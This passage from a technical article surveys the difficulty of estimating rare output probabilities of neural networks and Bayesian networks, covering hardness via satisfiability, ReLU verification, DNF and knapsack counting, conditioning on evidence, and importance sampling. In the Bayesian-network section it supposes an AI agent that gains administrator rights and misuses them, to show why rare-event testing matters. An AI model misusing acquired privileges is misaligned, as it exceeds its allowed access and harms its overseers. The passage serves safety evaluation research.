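| 20 (the example formula) | 81 of 256 | 40.5/256 to 162/256 |

The first range doesn't overlap with the others, so an estimate within a factor of 2 still shows whether $F$ is satisfiable. In general, an estimate within a factor of $c$ works if $c^2 \le 2^m$. Two padding bits are enough for a factor of 2, and 40 are enough for a factor of a million.

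The number of padding bits can also grow with the formula. With $m = n^2$, nearly all of the network's $N = n + m + 1$ input bits are padding, and the argument rules out even a guarantee within a factor of $2^{m/2}$, which is close to $2^{N/2}$. But any positive $p$ lies between $2^{-N}$ and 1, so a fixed guess of $2^{-N/2}$ is always within a factor of $2^{N/2}$. Unless P = NP, no fast method can do much better than this guess on the worst networks.

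### Why additive estimates escape

An additive guarantee is easy to meet on the same networks. For a formula over 100 variables, an estimate of 0 is within $10^{-4}$ of the truth whether the formula has no satisfying assignment or just one, so a method can meet the guarantee without determining which case holds. With as few as 13 variables, some estimate is within $10^{-4}$ of the truth in both cases.

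To separate a probability of 0 from one of $2^{-n}$, the additive error must be below $2^{-(n+1)}$. Hoeffding's formula then gives more than $2\ln(2/\delta) \cdot 4^n$ runs, far more than the $2^n$ needed to try every input. Multiplying an estimate this precise by $2^n$ and rounding would give the exact number of satisfying assignments. So additive estimation is easy only while the running time may grow with $1/\varepsilon$, and a method whose running time grew only with the number of decimal places of accuracy would also solve satisfiability.

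If NP is not inside BPP, no fast procedure can turn unsatisfiable formulas into networks with $p$ near 0 and satisfiable ones into networks with $p$ above 0.1. If one existed, a few thousand samples would decide satisfiability with high confidence, which would place NP inside BPP. Running 1,000 copies of a network and accepting if any copy accepts raises $p$ from $2^{-100}$ to only about $1{,}000 \times 2^{-100}$. Conditioning on a rare event can raise a very small probability to above 0.1, which is why Bayesian networks with evidence behave differently.

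The satisfiability argument does not apply to a mixed guarantee with a fixed floor $\tau$, for the same reason that it does not apply to an additive one. In the padded networks, for example, $p$ can be below $\tau$ whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

### Verification of ReLU networks

Researchers who verify neural networks had already met this difficulty. A verifier decides whether any allowed input to a network leads to a forbidden output. When the inputs are random bits, this is the question of whether $p$ is positive, so a relative estimate of $p$ answers it. *Reluplex* argues that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

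Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found gaps in the proof. The original inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof needs extra units to force them close to 0 or 1. For a small number $\epsilon$, these units compute

$$\max(0,\, \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \epsilon),$$

and the proof requires the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But every $x$ from 0 to 1 passes this test. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, for example, both terms are 0. Sälzer and Lange instead used

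$$\max(0,\, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Katz and colleagues made their own repair in a longer version of their paper. The gap does not affect the argument about $p$, since coin flips produce only zeros and ones.

The other gap concerned membership in NP, which requires a short proof of every "yes". The original argument used the unsafe input itself as the proof, without showing that its real-number coordinates can be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are active. Given the list, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can find an unsafe input in polynomial time. If the number of ReLU units is fixed, verification also takes polynomial time, because an algorithm can try every list.

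The problem stays hard under other restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange proved that one hidden layer is enough for hardness, and that the weights and biases can be limited to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single real-valued input and only four units in each layer, if the number of layers can grow. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time.

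Estimating $p$ is also hard when the inputs are continuous. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a ReLU network with $4n + 2k + 1$ units, not counting its inputs, for a formula with $n$ variables and $k$ clauses. On a 0/1 input, the network outputs the number of clauses that the input satisfies. On any other input, it outputs at most the value for the 0/1 input obtained by rounding each coordinate.

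Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the detector flags any output of at least $k - \tfrac12$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds $k - 1$, so $p = 0$. If some assignment satisfies it, the output is $k$ at that corner of the input cube. The output stays at or above $k - \tfrac12$ as long as no coordinate moves more than $1/(4k)$ from the corner, so $p$ is at least $(4k)^{-n}$. A relative estimate therefore decides satisfiability for continuous inputs too.

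A verifier's "yes" shows only that $p$ is positive, so, as Marzari and colleagues point out, it cannot show which of two unsafe networks is safer. Their exact counting method runs a verifier repeatedly, splitting the input region until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, it finds 8,951 unsafe points among 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. The number of parts grows too quickly for the method to handle even moderately large networks. Their faster randomised method keeps one part after each split, scales up the count in the last remaining part, and returns a probabilistic lower bound on the violation rate.

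### What the result assumes

For deterministic methods, the hardness result depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as still open on December 3, 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that many researchers saw as a step towards it. Quanta says it is unclear whether the proofs bear on P versus NP, and Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

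If P equalled NP, fast relative estimates would exist for every network that takes random bits. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomised algorithm can count solutions approximately if it can solve satisfiability quickly. The algorithm adds random constraints, each requiring the sum of a random set of input bits to be even or odd. Each constraint removes about half of the accepted inputs. If some accepted input typically satisfies all the constraints when there are 30, but not when there are many more, then there are about $2^{30}$ accepted inputs. Repetition and the copying trick above then improve the accuracy. Relative estimation for all networks therefore has a fast randomised algorithm exactly when satisfiability does.

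The result also covers only the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard when independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, so the difficulty does not always depend on precisely chosen weights. The proof uses four ReLU units for each clause and makes the gap between the "yes" and "no" cases grow in proportion to the number of clauses $k$. The gap remains after the noise is added with probability at least $1 - e^{-k/8}$. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no verifier that is always correct can have an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, its numerical precision and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. The theorem is about verification, and its starting networks are still worst-case ones, so it does not establish how hard randomly generated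 or trained networks are.

### Formulas in disjunctive form

For some families of networks, a relative estimate can be computed quickly even when $p$ is far too small for sampling. The best-known example reverses the roles of AND and OR. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses, each an AND of literals. The corresponding network has one hidden unit per clause and outputs 1 if any of those units is on. A list of trigger patterns has this form if each pattern fixes some input bits and any one pattern causes the bad output.

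Finding an accepted input is now easy. One deletes any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, since it can never hold, then picks a remaining clause and makes its literals true. Exact counting is still #P-complete, and plain sampling can fail badly. With 1,000 clauses of 50 literals each, $p$ is at most $9 \times 10^{-13}$, and an estimate within 10% could take more than $10^{15}$ runs.

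Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a much faster method in 1983. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) describes its basic form. A clause with $w$ literals holds with probability $2^{-w}$. Let $W$ be the sum of these probabilities over all clauses.

1. Pick a clause at random, with chances proportional to the clause probabilities.
2. Make its literals true and set the other variables by coin flips.
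3. Count the clauses that this assignment satisfies. Call the number $L$, which is at least 1, and record $1/L$.
4. Repeat, average the recorded values, and multiply the average by $W$.

The factor $1/L$ corrects for double counting. An assignment that satisfies $L$ clauses can be drawn through any of them, so it appears with probability $L \cdot 2^{-n}/W$. Weighting it by $1/L$ leaves $2^{-n}/W$ for every satisfying assignment. The average of $1/L$ is therefore $p/W$, and multiplying by $W$ gives $p$. For example, take $(x_1 \land x_2) \lor (x_2 \land x_3)$, which 3 of 8 assignments satisfy. Each clause has probability 1/4, so $W = 1/2$. Whichever clause is drawn, the remaining variable is equally likely to make $L$ 1 or 2. The average of $1/L$ is therefore 3/4, which gives $p = 3/4 \times 1/2 = 3/8$.

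With $k$ clauses, $1/L$ is never below $1/k$. The average is therefore never tiny, however small $p$ is, and the zero-one estimator theorem gives a sufficient number of runs:

$$\frac{4k\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 clauses, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.5 million runs.

Each run checks all 1,000 clauses, for a total of 1.5 billion checks. A later version by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras avoids most of this work by testing randomly chosen clauses until one of them holds. It needs about 3.2 million clause checks in total, according to the formula in *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020). For each run, Burkhardt and colleagues instead draw a random whole number $R$ that is at least $L$ with probability exactly $1/L$, and abandon the run as soon as they find more than $R$ true clauses. With $\varepsilon = \delta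 = 0.05$, their program took 6.4 hours on formulas with 100 million variables and 100 million clauses. Their implementation of the older algorithm took 5.5 hours for 100,000 variables and did not finish within a day for a million.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the method applies to more than formulas. It works for any event that is a union of simpler sets if one can compute the size of each set, draw random members from it and test whether a given input belongs to it.

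The negation of a 3-CNF formula is a DNF formula, so it is easy to estimate the probability $1 - p$ that a 3-CNF formula fails to within a small relative error. Estimating the probability $p$ that it holds to the same relative accuracy is still hard. The example formula fails if $\lnot x_1 \land x_3 \land \lnot x_4$, or $x_2 \land \lnot x_3 \land x_5$, or $\lnot x_2 \land x_4 \land \lnot x_5$ holds. No assignment satisfies two of these, so $L$ is always 1 and the Karp–Luby method returns $W = 3/8$ exactly, which gives $p = 5/8$. But if a formula has $1 - p = 1$, an estimate of $1 - p$ within 1% is consistent with any $p$ from 0 to about 0.01. Multiplying a 3-CNF formula out into DNF doesn't help, since $k$ clauses can turn into $3^k$ terms.

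### A single threshold unit

A threshold unit on bits outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is at most $T$. Swapping 0 and 1 for some inputs and adjusting $T$ makes all the weights non-negative. Counting the inputs on which the unit outputs 1 is then the knapsack counting problem, which asks how many sets of items have total weight at most $T$, given $n$ items with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. If $T$ is not negative, the empty set is a solution.

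Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, note that exact counting is #P-complete but that fast relative approximations have existed since Ben Morris and Alistair Sinclair's work in 1999. For whole-number weights, the standard exact method fills in a table. Let $S(i, j)$ be the number of sets drawn from the first $i$ items whose total weight is at most $j$. Each such set either leaves out item $i$ or includes it, so

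$$S(i, j) = S(i-1,\, j) + S(i-1,\, j - w_i).$$

The table has a column for every possible total up to $T$, which is far too many if the weights have, say, 50 digits.

Martin Dyer found a way around this in 2003. A simple version of his method first discards items heavier than $T$, which no solution can contain. It then replaces each weight $w_i$ by $n^2 w_i / T$, rounded down, and replaces the limit by $n^2$. The new table has only about $n^2$ columns. Because the weights are rounded down, every true solution still fits under the new limit, but so do some sets that are slightly too heavy.

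Each of these extra sets exceeds the true limit $T$ by less than $T/n$. It has at most $n$ items and their total weight is above $T$, so its heaviest item weighs more than $T/n$, and removing that item leaves a true solution. At most $n$ extra sets can lead to the same true solution, so true solutions make up at least $1/(n+1)$ of the sets that pass the rounded test.

Working backwards through the table, one can draw sets uniformly at random from those that pass the rounded test and check each against the real weights. Multiplying the fraction that also pass this check by the number of sets that pass the rounded test gives the estimate. Sets that pass both tests are now common among the draws, and for 100 items about 150,000 draws give an error within 10% with 95% confidence. According to Jin and colleagues, the fastest randomised algorithm now takes about $n^{1.5}/\varepsilon^2$ steps and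 their own deterministic algorithm takes about $n^{2.4}/\varepsilon^{1.4}$, both up to logarithmic factors. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) gives one of the first deterministic methods.

The probability that an AND of several threshold units accepts can be easy or hard to estimate with a relative guarantee. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) gives fast relative estimates for any fixed number of knapsack limits, although the running time grows steeply with that number. Its weights are all non-negative, so the empty set satisfies every limit. If the weights can have opposite signs, two units are enough to make estimation hard. One unit can require a total of at most $T$ and the other a total of at least $T$, so that together they accept only sets that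 weigh exactly $T$. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

### Convex regions under Gaussian inputs

In the third exception, the input is continuous: a point in $n$ dimensions whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The network accepts a convex region, meaning that the line segment between any two accepted points stays inside the region. A ReLU network does this, for example, if it has no negative weights after its first layer and accepts when its output is below some limit.

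*Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) gives an algorithm that estimates the probability of such a region to within relative error $\varepsilon$ in about $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step tests whether one point lies in the region. The region must contain the ball of radius 1 around the origin, but its probability can still be tiny. In 100 dimensions, a random Gaussian point usually lies about 10 from the origin, so the unit ball has probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-80}$.

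Their method starts with a Gaussian distribution so narrow that almost all of it lies inside the unit ball, and widens it in small stages until it matches the real input distribution. At each stage, a random walk inside the region draws points from the current Gaussian. These points are used to estimate the ratio by which the integral over the region changes when the Gaussian widens to the next stage. Each ratio is moderate, so it is easy to estimate, and multiplying the ratios gives the tiny probability. The theoretical step counts hide very large constants. In the version written out for ordinary volume, the length of each random walk includes a factor of $10^{16}$.

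### What the easy cases have in common

In all three exceptions, finding an accepted input is easy. Satisfying any one clause is enough for a DNF formula, the empty set works for a threshold unit, and the origin works for the convex region. *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF* (2013) considers only formulas with an easily found satisfying assignment, because the only relative approximation of zero is zero itself. The search described earlier shows that if a family of networks has fast relative estimates, and fixing an input bit always gives another network in the family, then finding an accepted input is easy for the whole family.

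An easily found accepted input does not make $p$ easy to estimate, since the padded network always accepts the all-ones input and its $p$ is still hard to estimate. The algorithms for the three exceptions can also draw accepted inputs roughly at random, by picking a clause, tracing back through a table or walking around a convex region. Doing this for the padded network would solve satisfiability, because whenever $F$ is satisfiable, a random accepted input contains a satisfying assignment with probability above $1 - 2^{-m}$.

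## Bayesian networks and the cost of conditioning on rare evidence

Drawing a random accepted input means conditioning on the network's acceptance, however rare that is. In the early 1990s, computer scientists found that conditioning removes the advantage of additive error in Bayesian networks. For some conditional probabilities, no fast method can guarantee an estimate even within 0.49 of the true value unless P = NP.

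### A three-node example

A Bayesian network, or belief network, describes how several random variables depend on each other. Each variable is a node in a graph, and arrows run to it from the variables that directly influence it, which are its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of one entry from each table:

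$$\Pr[x_1, \dots, x_n] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i].$$

As *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) points out, computing this product takes only linear time.

For example, suppose a patient has an infection with probability 0.01 and, independently, an allergy with probability 0.1. Either can cause a cough, so the cough node has two parents and the following table.

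| Infection | Allergy | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

The probability of an infection, no allergy and a cough is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072.

Inference means computing the probability of some variables' values from the tables. Without any evidence, a doctor might ask how likely a cough is. Adding the probabilities of the four ways to have one gives 0.04671. After observing a cough, which is evidence, the doctor might ask how likely an infection is. An infection and a cough occur together with probability 0.0081, so the probability of an infection given the cough is 0.0081/0.04671, or about 17%.

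With $n$ yes-or-no variables, such sums can have up to $2^n$ terms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) gives a simple construction that shows why. Each variable of a logical formula becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2. Each "and", "or" or "not" becomes a node whose table is the truth table of that operation. The last node is true with probability $S/2^n$, where $S$ is the number of satisfying assignments and $n$ is now the number of variables in the formula. For the formula $\lnot(x_1 \lor x_2) \land \lnot x_3$, only one of the eight assignments works, so the probability is 1/8. Computing this probability exactly for any formula would show whether $S$ is zero, which is NP-hard to decide.

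Exact inference is fast when the graph is close enough to a tree and each variable has few possible values, because an algorithm can then combine the tables piece by piece without listing all the assignments.

### Estimates with and without evidence

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby asked whether approximate answers are easier to compute than exact ones. As Pradhan and Dagum restate their definitions, an absolute approximation estimates $\Pr[X = x \mid E = e]$ with a guaranteed bound on the additive error, and a relative approximation does so with a bound on the relative error. Whether approximation is easier depends on the kind of error and on whether the query includes evidence.

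| | Additive error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | Fast, by sampling | NP-hard |
| With evidence | NP-hard for every error below 1/2 | NP-hard |

Without evidence, forward sampling meets the additive guarantee. It draws each node after its parents and counts how often the event occurs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the additive error as it does for a neural network. Guaranteeing a relative error is hard, because an estimate of the last node's probability with that guarantee in Kwisthout's construction would be enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

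Conditioning on evidence makes it hard to estimate a probability to within any additive error below 1/2. An error of at most 1/2 requires no computation, because always answering 1/2 achieves it. According to Kwisthout, the hardness proof by Dagum and Luby needs only one evidence node and at most three parents per node. Randomised methods do not avoid the problem, since Huggins notes that a fast one would put NP inside RP.

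### Why conditioning defeats additive error

The padded network used earlier for relative error also gives a short proof of the conditional result. With $m$ padding bits and a formula $F$ that has $S$ satisfying assignments, it accepts $2^m S + 1$ inputs, and $b$ is 0 in all but one of them. So

$$\Pr[\,b = 0 \mid \text{accept}\,] = \frac{2^m S}{2^m S + 1}.$$

This probability is 0 if $F$ is unsatisfiable and at least $2^m/(2^m + 1)$ if $F$ is satisfiable. For example, it is 4/5 with two padding bits and a single satisfying assignment.

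An estimate with additive error $\varepsilon$ therefore shows whether $F$ is satisfiable as long as

$$2^m > \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Six padding bits are enough for an error of 0.49, and 13 for 0.4999. We turn the padded network into a Bayesian network by making each input bit a fair coin and each logical operation a node, with acceptance as the only evidence.

A conditional probability is a ratio, $\Pr[h, e]/\Pr[e]$, where $h$ is the event of interest and $e$ is the evidence. In this proof, both probabilities are tiny. For a formula with 100 variables, one satisfying assignment and six padding bits, the numerator is $64/2^{107}$ and the denominator is $65/2^{107}$. Both are about $4 \times 10^{-31}$, but their ratio is 0.985. An additive method can return 0 for both, and the ratio can't be computed from those estimates.

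More generally, suppose that the estimates of numerator and denominator are each off by at most $\eta$, with $\eta$ smaller than $\Pr[e]$. The error in the ratio is then at most

$$\frac{2\eta}{\Pr[e] - \eta}.$$

The estimated conditional probability is useful only if $\eta$ is well below $\Pr[e]$, so the denominator needs good relative accuracy. If both estimates are instead within a factor $c$ of the true values, their ratio is within a factor $c^2$ of the true conditional probability, however small $\Pr[e]$ is.

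Rejection sampling avoids separate estimates by running forward sampling, discarding every run that does not match the evidence, and counting how often $h$ occurs in the rest. An additive error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 matching runs, and getting each matching run takes $1/\Pr[e]$ forward runs on average. If the evidence has probability $10^{-6}$, the estimate requires about 18 billion forward runs.

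A conditional probability can describe how often an AI model misbehaves in a situation that almost never arises in testing. Suppose that an AI agent acquires administrator rights in one run out of ten million and misuses them half the time. The overall probability of misuse is $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so an estimate of 0 has a negligible additive error. The probability of misuse given administrator rights is 0.5, but there is about a 90% chance that the agent never acquires those rights in a million test runs.

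Conditioning on a rare situation is hard when the tester can recognise the situation but cannot produce it on demand. If it is enough to give the agent administrator rights at the start, the tester can do that in every run, and conditioning becomes a change of input distribution. However, an agent that acquired the rights by its own efforts may behave differently from one that received them at the start. In a Bayesian network, evidence on nodes without parents is similarly easy to handle, because one can set those nodes and sample the rest.

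### How the hard cases compare

Huggins writes that Dan Roth strengthened Dagum and Luby's result by showing that relative approximation is #P-complete, which would make it as hard as exact counting. The abstract of Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996) makes a weaker claim: counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for very restricted formulas, such as those without negations, and approximating the count is also intractable for most of these restricted kinds. The abstract does not name a complexity class for the approximation problem.

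Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, cite Roth for the #P-hardness of exact inference. They place randomised relative approximation much lower in complexity because, as in Stockmeyer's method, it can be done with a fast satisfiability solver. Their 2016 algorithm calls the solver on the order of $\log n \cdot \log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times for a formula with $n$ variables.

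If relative approximation were #P-complete, that algorithm could solve every problem in #P. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, it could also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that starts with P and NP. The hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

The same algorithm works for conditional probabilities. Inference reduces to counting, so a SAT solver can be used to get relative estimates of $\Pr[h, e]$ and $\Pr[e]$, and dividing the first by the second gives one of $\Pr[h \mid e]$. That estimate also has a small additive error, because no probability exceeds 1. All three NP-hard entries in the table are therefore about as hard as satisfiability, and exact inference is probably much harder.

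### Networks without extreme probabilities

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a large class of networks for which relative estimates can be computed quickly even with evidence. The tables in these networks must contain no extreme probabilities, as measured by the local variance bound.

For a node $X$ and one of its values $x$, let $l$ and $u$ be the smallest and largest probabilities of $X = x$ in the node's table, over all combinations of the parents' values. The local variance bound $\Gamma$ is the largest ratio $u/l$ over all nodes and values. In the medical example, the probability of a cough ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, a ratio of 90, and the probability of no cough ranges from 0.1 to 0.99, a ratio of 9.9. The infection and allergy nodes have no parents, so their ratios are 1 and $\Gamma = 90$.

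$\Gamma$ depends on how much a node's probability can change with its parents' values, so a small probability does not by itself make $\Gamma$ large. If only one person in a billion had the infection, the ratio for that node would still be 1.

Pradhan and Dagum describe the algorithm, called bounded variance, for a query $X = x$ and evidence $E = e$:

1. Set the query node and the evidence nodes to their given values, and draw the other nodes in order, each after its parents.
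2. Multiply together the table probabilities of the values that were set, and divide by the product of their upper limits $u$. The result is the run's score.
3. Repeat until the scores add up to at least $4(e-2)(1+\varepsilon)\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $e$ is here the constant 2.718.
4. Multiply the average score by the product of the upper limits, which gives an estimate of $\Pr[X = x, E = e]$.
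5. Do the same with only the evidence nodes set, to estimate $\Pr[E = e]$, and divide.

If steps 1 and 2 set $k$ nodes, every score lies between $\Gamma^{-k}$ and 1. The number of runs, before rounding up, is therefore never more than

$$\frac{4(e-2)(1+\varepsilon)\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\;\Gamma^{k}.$$

The running time is polynomial in the network's size, in $1/\varepsilon$ and in $\ln(1/\delta)$, but exponential in $k$, the number of query and evidence nodes. If $k$ is fixed and $\Gamma$ is at most a fixed power of the network's size, the running time is polynomial. As *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) notes, the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ makes the time exponential in the number of digits requested.

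The saving in runs can be large. If the infection in the example has probability $10^{-9}$, a patient with a cough has it with probability $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the scores must add up to about 1,170. This takes about 1,300 runs for the numerator and 27,000 for the denominator, and their ratio is within about 22% of the truth with at least 90% confidence. Forward sampling would need about 1.8 trillion runs to estimate the numerator alone to within 10%.

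The exponent $k$ is needed because many weak pieces of evidence can have the same effect as one extreme piece. For example, a node that is 1 with probability 2/3 if a clause holds and 1/3 if it fails has a ratio of only 2, but seeing 100 such nodes all equal to 1 favours the clause by a factor of $2^{100}$. Kwisthout reports that Dagum and Luby proved additive estimation NP-hard for every bound on $\Gamma$ above 1 when the number of evidence nodes is unlimited.

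Pradhan and Dagum tested the algorithm on a 146-node medical network simple enough to solve exactly. They generated 65 cases, each with 1 to 91 observations. In more than a tenth of the cases, the evidence had a probability of around $10^{-8}$ or less. They asked for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence but stopped every method after 50,000 iterations. The comparison method, likelihood weighting, fixes only the evidence nodes, so the query value has to occur by chance in the samples.

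| Method | Average network samples | Mean relative error | Cases with an error above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | 80,562 | 2.13% | 11.11% |
| Likelihood weighting | 50,000 | 30.04% | 79.37% |
| Likelihood weighting, longer run | 100,000 | 16.67% | 73.02% |

The bounded-variance algorithm missed the 5% target more often than its guarantee allows, though in all but one of those cases the cap had stopped it before it completed 30% of the required iterations. A user could see this from the running total of scores, whereas likelihood weighting gave no such warning.

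Dagum and Luby also made the algorithm deterministic by replacing its random bits with pseudorandom ones. The deterministic version takes up to $2^{(\log n)^d}$ steps, where $d$ grows in proportion to the depth of the network. This bound is less than exponential, but more than polynomial once $d$ exceeds 1.

### Splitting a small probability into large factors

Dagum and Chavez's 1993 algorithm instead writes a small probability in terms of factors that are each at least one half. It estimates these factors rather than the small probability itself, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each one well.

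In the original medical example, the algorithm would estimate the probability of having both an infection and a cough by first choosing a value for allergy. Among patients who have both, 8 in 9 have no allergy, so the algorithm picks "no allergy" as the more likely value and estimates its conditional probability as 8/9. The tables then give the exact probability of infection, cough and no allergy together, 0.0072. Dividing by 8/9 gives 0.0081.

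Computing the probability of a cough requires two conditional probabilities. Given a cough, the probability of no infection is 0.827. Given a cough and no infection, the probability of an allergy is 0.769. The complete assignment (cough, no infection, allergy) has probability 0.0297, and dividing this by both conditional probabilities gives 0.0467 as the probability of a cough. The ratio 0.0081/0.0467 is again about 17%.

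One of the two values of a yes-or-no variable always has conditional probability at least one half, so the method works for any target probability, however small. With $r$ variables to fill in, each factor can have a relative error of only about $\varepsilon/r$, so the number of samples per factor grows as $r^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The difficult step is drawing the samples, because they must come from the distribution conditioned on the evidence. Dagum and Chavez use a random walk over complete assignments that keeps the evidence fixed and changes at most one other variable at each step. They choose the step probabilities so that, in the long run, the fraction of steps the walk spends at each assignment approaches that assignment's conditional probability.

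The walk's running time depends on the dependence value, which is the product of one ratio for each unobserved node. The ratio measures how strongly the node's unobserved parents can change its probabilities, and it is 1 if the observed values determine all the parents. The bound on the running time grows with the fourth power of this value. For 100 nodes, the fourth power is about 54 if each ratio is 1.01 and about $4 \times 10^{16}$ if each is 1.1. So the method is fast only when nearly all the dependencies are very weak.

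Within that class, the rarity of the evidence does not affect the bound, and more evidence often helps because it lowers the dependence value. Dagum and Chavez also prove that exact inference stays NP-hard even when the dependence value is arbitrarily close to 1, so approximation is easier than exact inference for these networks if P ≠ NP.

### A map of what helps

Kwisthout collects these results and asks which features of a problem must be bounded to make estimation fast. He calls a case tractable if a randomised algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the network, even if it grows exponentially in the bounded features. The table gives the main cases with evidence, for a fixed error $\varepsilon$, and differs from Kwisthout's own in the second and third rows.

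| What is bounded | Additive error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evidence nodes and of parents per node | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Rarity of the evidence | Fast | NP-hard |
| Smallness of the conditional probability | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Local variance bound and number of evidence nodes | Fast | Fast |
| Dependence value | Fast | Fast |

Kwisthout lists relative error with common evidence as an open problem, but a trick from elsewhere in his paper settles it. The trick is to add an unconnected coin flip to the Bayesian network for a formula and condition on its outcome. This evidence has probability 1/2 and is independent of the formula, so the conditional probability is still $S/2^n$, and a relative estimate still decides satisfiability.

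In the third row, Kwisthout lists approximation as fast for both kinds of error, because the zero-one estimator theorem needs few samples when the conditional probability is large. But those samples must come from the conditional distribution, which can be hard to sample from. For example, we can give the padded network an extra node that is 1 with probability 0.9 if $b = 0$ and 0.3 if $b = 1$. Given acceptance, this node is 1 with probability 0.3 if the formula is unsatisfiable and about 0.9 if it is satisfiable. An estimate within 0.1 therefore decides satisfiability, even though the conditional probability is never below 0.3.

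Kwisthout's proposal for removing randomness from forward sampling has a gap too. He argues that if no node has more than $d$ parents, it is enough for any $d$ of the random bits to be independent, which a short list of bit strings can achieve. Two fair coins and a third bit that is 1 exactly when they differ give a counterexample for $d = 2$. Any two of these bits are independent, and a network in which no node has more than two parents can compute whether the number of 1s is odd. That number is odd half the time with three independent coins, but never with these bits. A correct proof of the claim would also have established that P = BPP, which he describes as a conjecture.

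### Neural networks as Bayesian networks

A neural network with random input bits is a Bayesian network. The input bits are nodes without parents, and each unit is a node whose parents are the units that feed into it. The parents' values determine the unit's value, so its conditional probability table contains only zeros and ones, the most extreme probabilities possible.

Yu and van Engelen (2012) point out in *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities* that a single zero in a table leaves the local variance bound undefined. Dagum and Chavez likewise assume that no table contains a zero. Neither positive result covers a neural network when the evidence is the output of a unit or detector. Large networks are also too densely connected for the exact methods that work on tree-like graphs.

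Sampling can still be practical when some probabilities are zero. Yu and van Engelen measured how often samplers waste a draw on an impossible combination of values. Samplers wasted 97% of draws in Munin, a medical network with 1,041 nodes, and 98% in Pathfinder, another medical network. At those rates, a useful draw takes 30 to 50 attempts, which is manageable. Samplers wasted 27% of draws in Andes, which has 223 nodes, and none in three other networks.

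The bound on the number of runs can be huge for a language model that picks its words at random, even though every word has a positive probability. One can treat each word as a node whose parents are all the earlier words. A word may have probability 0.99 after one text and $10^{-9}$ after another, a ratio of about a billion. If the evidence consists of ten such words, the bound contains a factor of about $10^{90}$.

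Adding noise to the detector would satisfy Dagum and Luby's condition for the evidence node, even if every hidden unit stayed deterministic. Suppose the detector raises a flag with probability 0.9 when the rare situation occurs and 0.1 when it does not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 9, and the flag is up in at least a tenth of all runs, so conditioning on it takes few samples. But if the situation has probability $10^{-6}$, it occurs in only about nine of every million flagged runs, so the estimate describes the model's behaviour in ordinary situations.

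## Estimating rare outputs of language models: methods, scores and results

No known fast algorithm guarantees a bound on relative error for trained language models. Researchers therefore use methods that can fail badly on some networks, and test them on outputs whose probabilities they have already measured by brute force. Most of these methods make the rare output common, then correct the estimate for that change.

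### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, called the proposal, which favours the rare output. It has four steps:

1. Choose $Q$ so that hits are common.
2. Draw $N$ inputs from $Q$ and run the network and detector on each.
3. For each hit, record the weight $D(x)/Q(x)$, the input's probability under $D$ divided by its probability under $Q$. For each miss, record 0.
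4. Average the $N$ recorded values.

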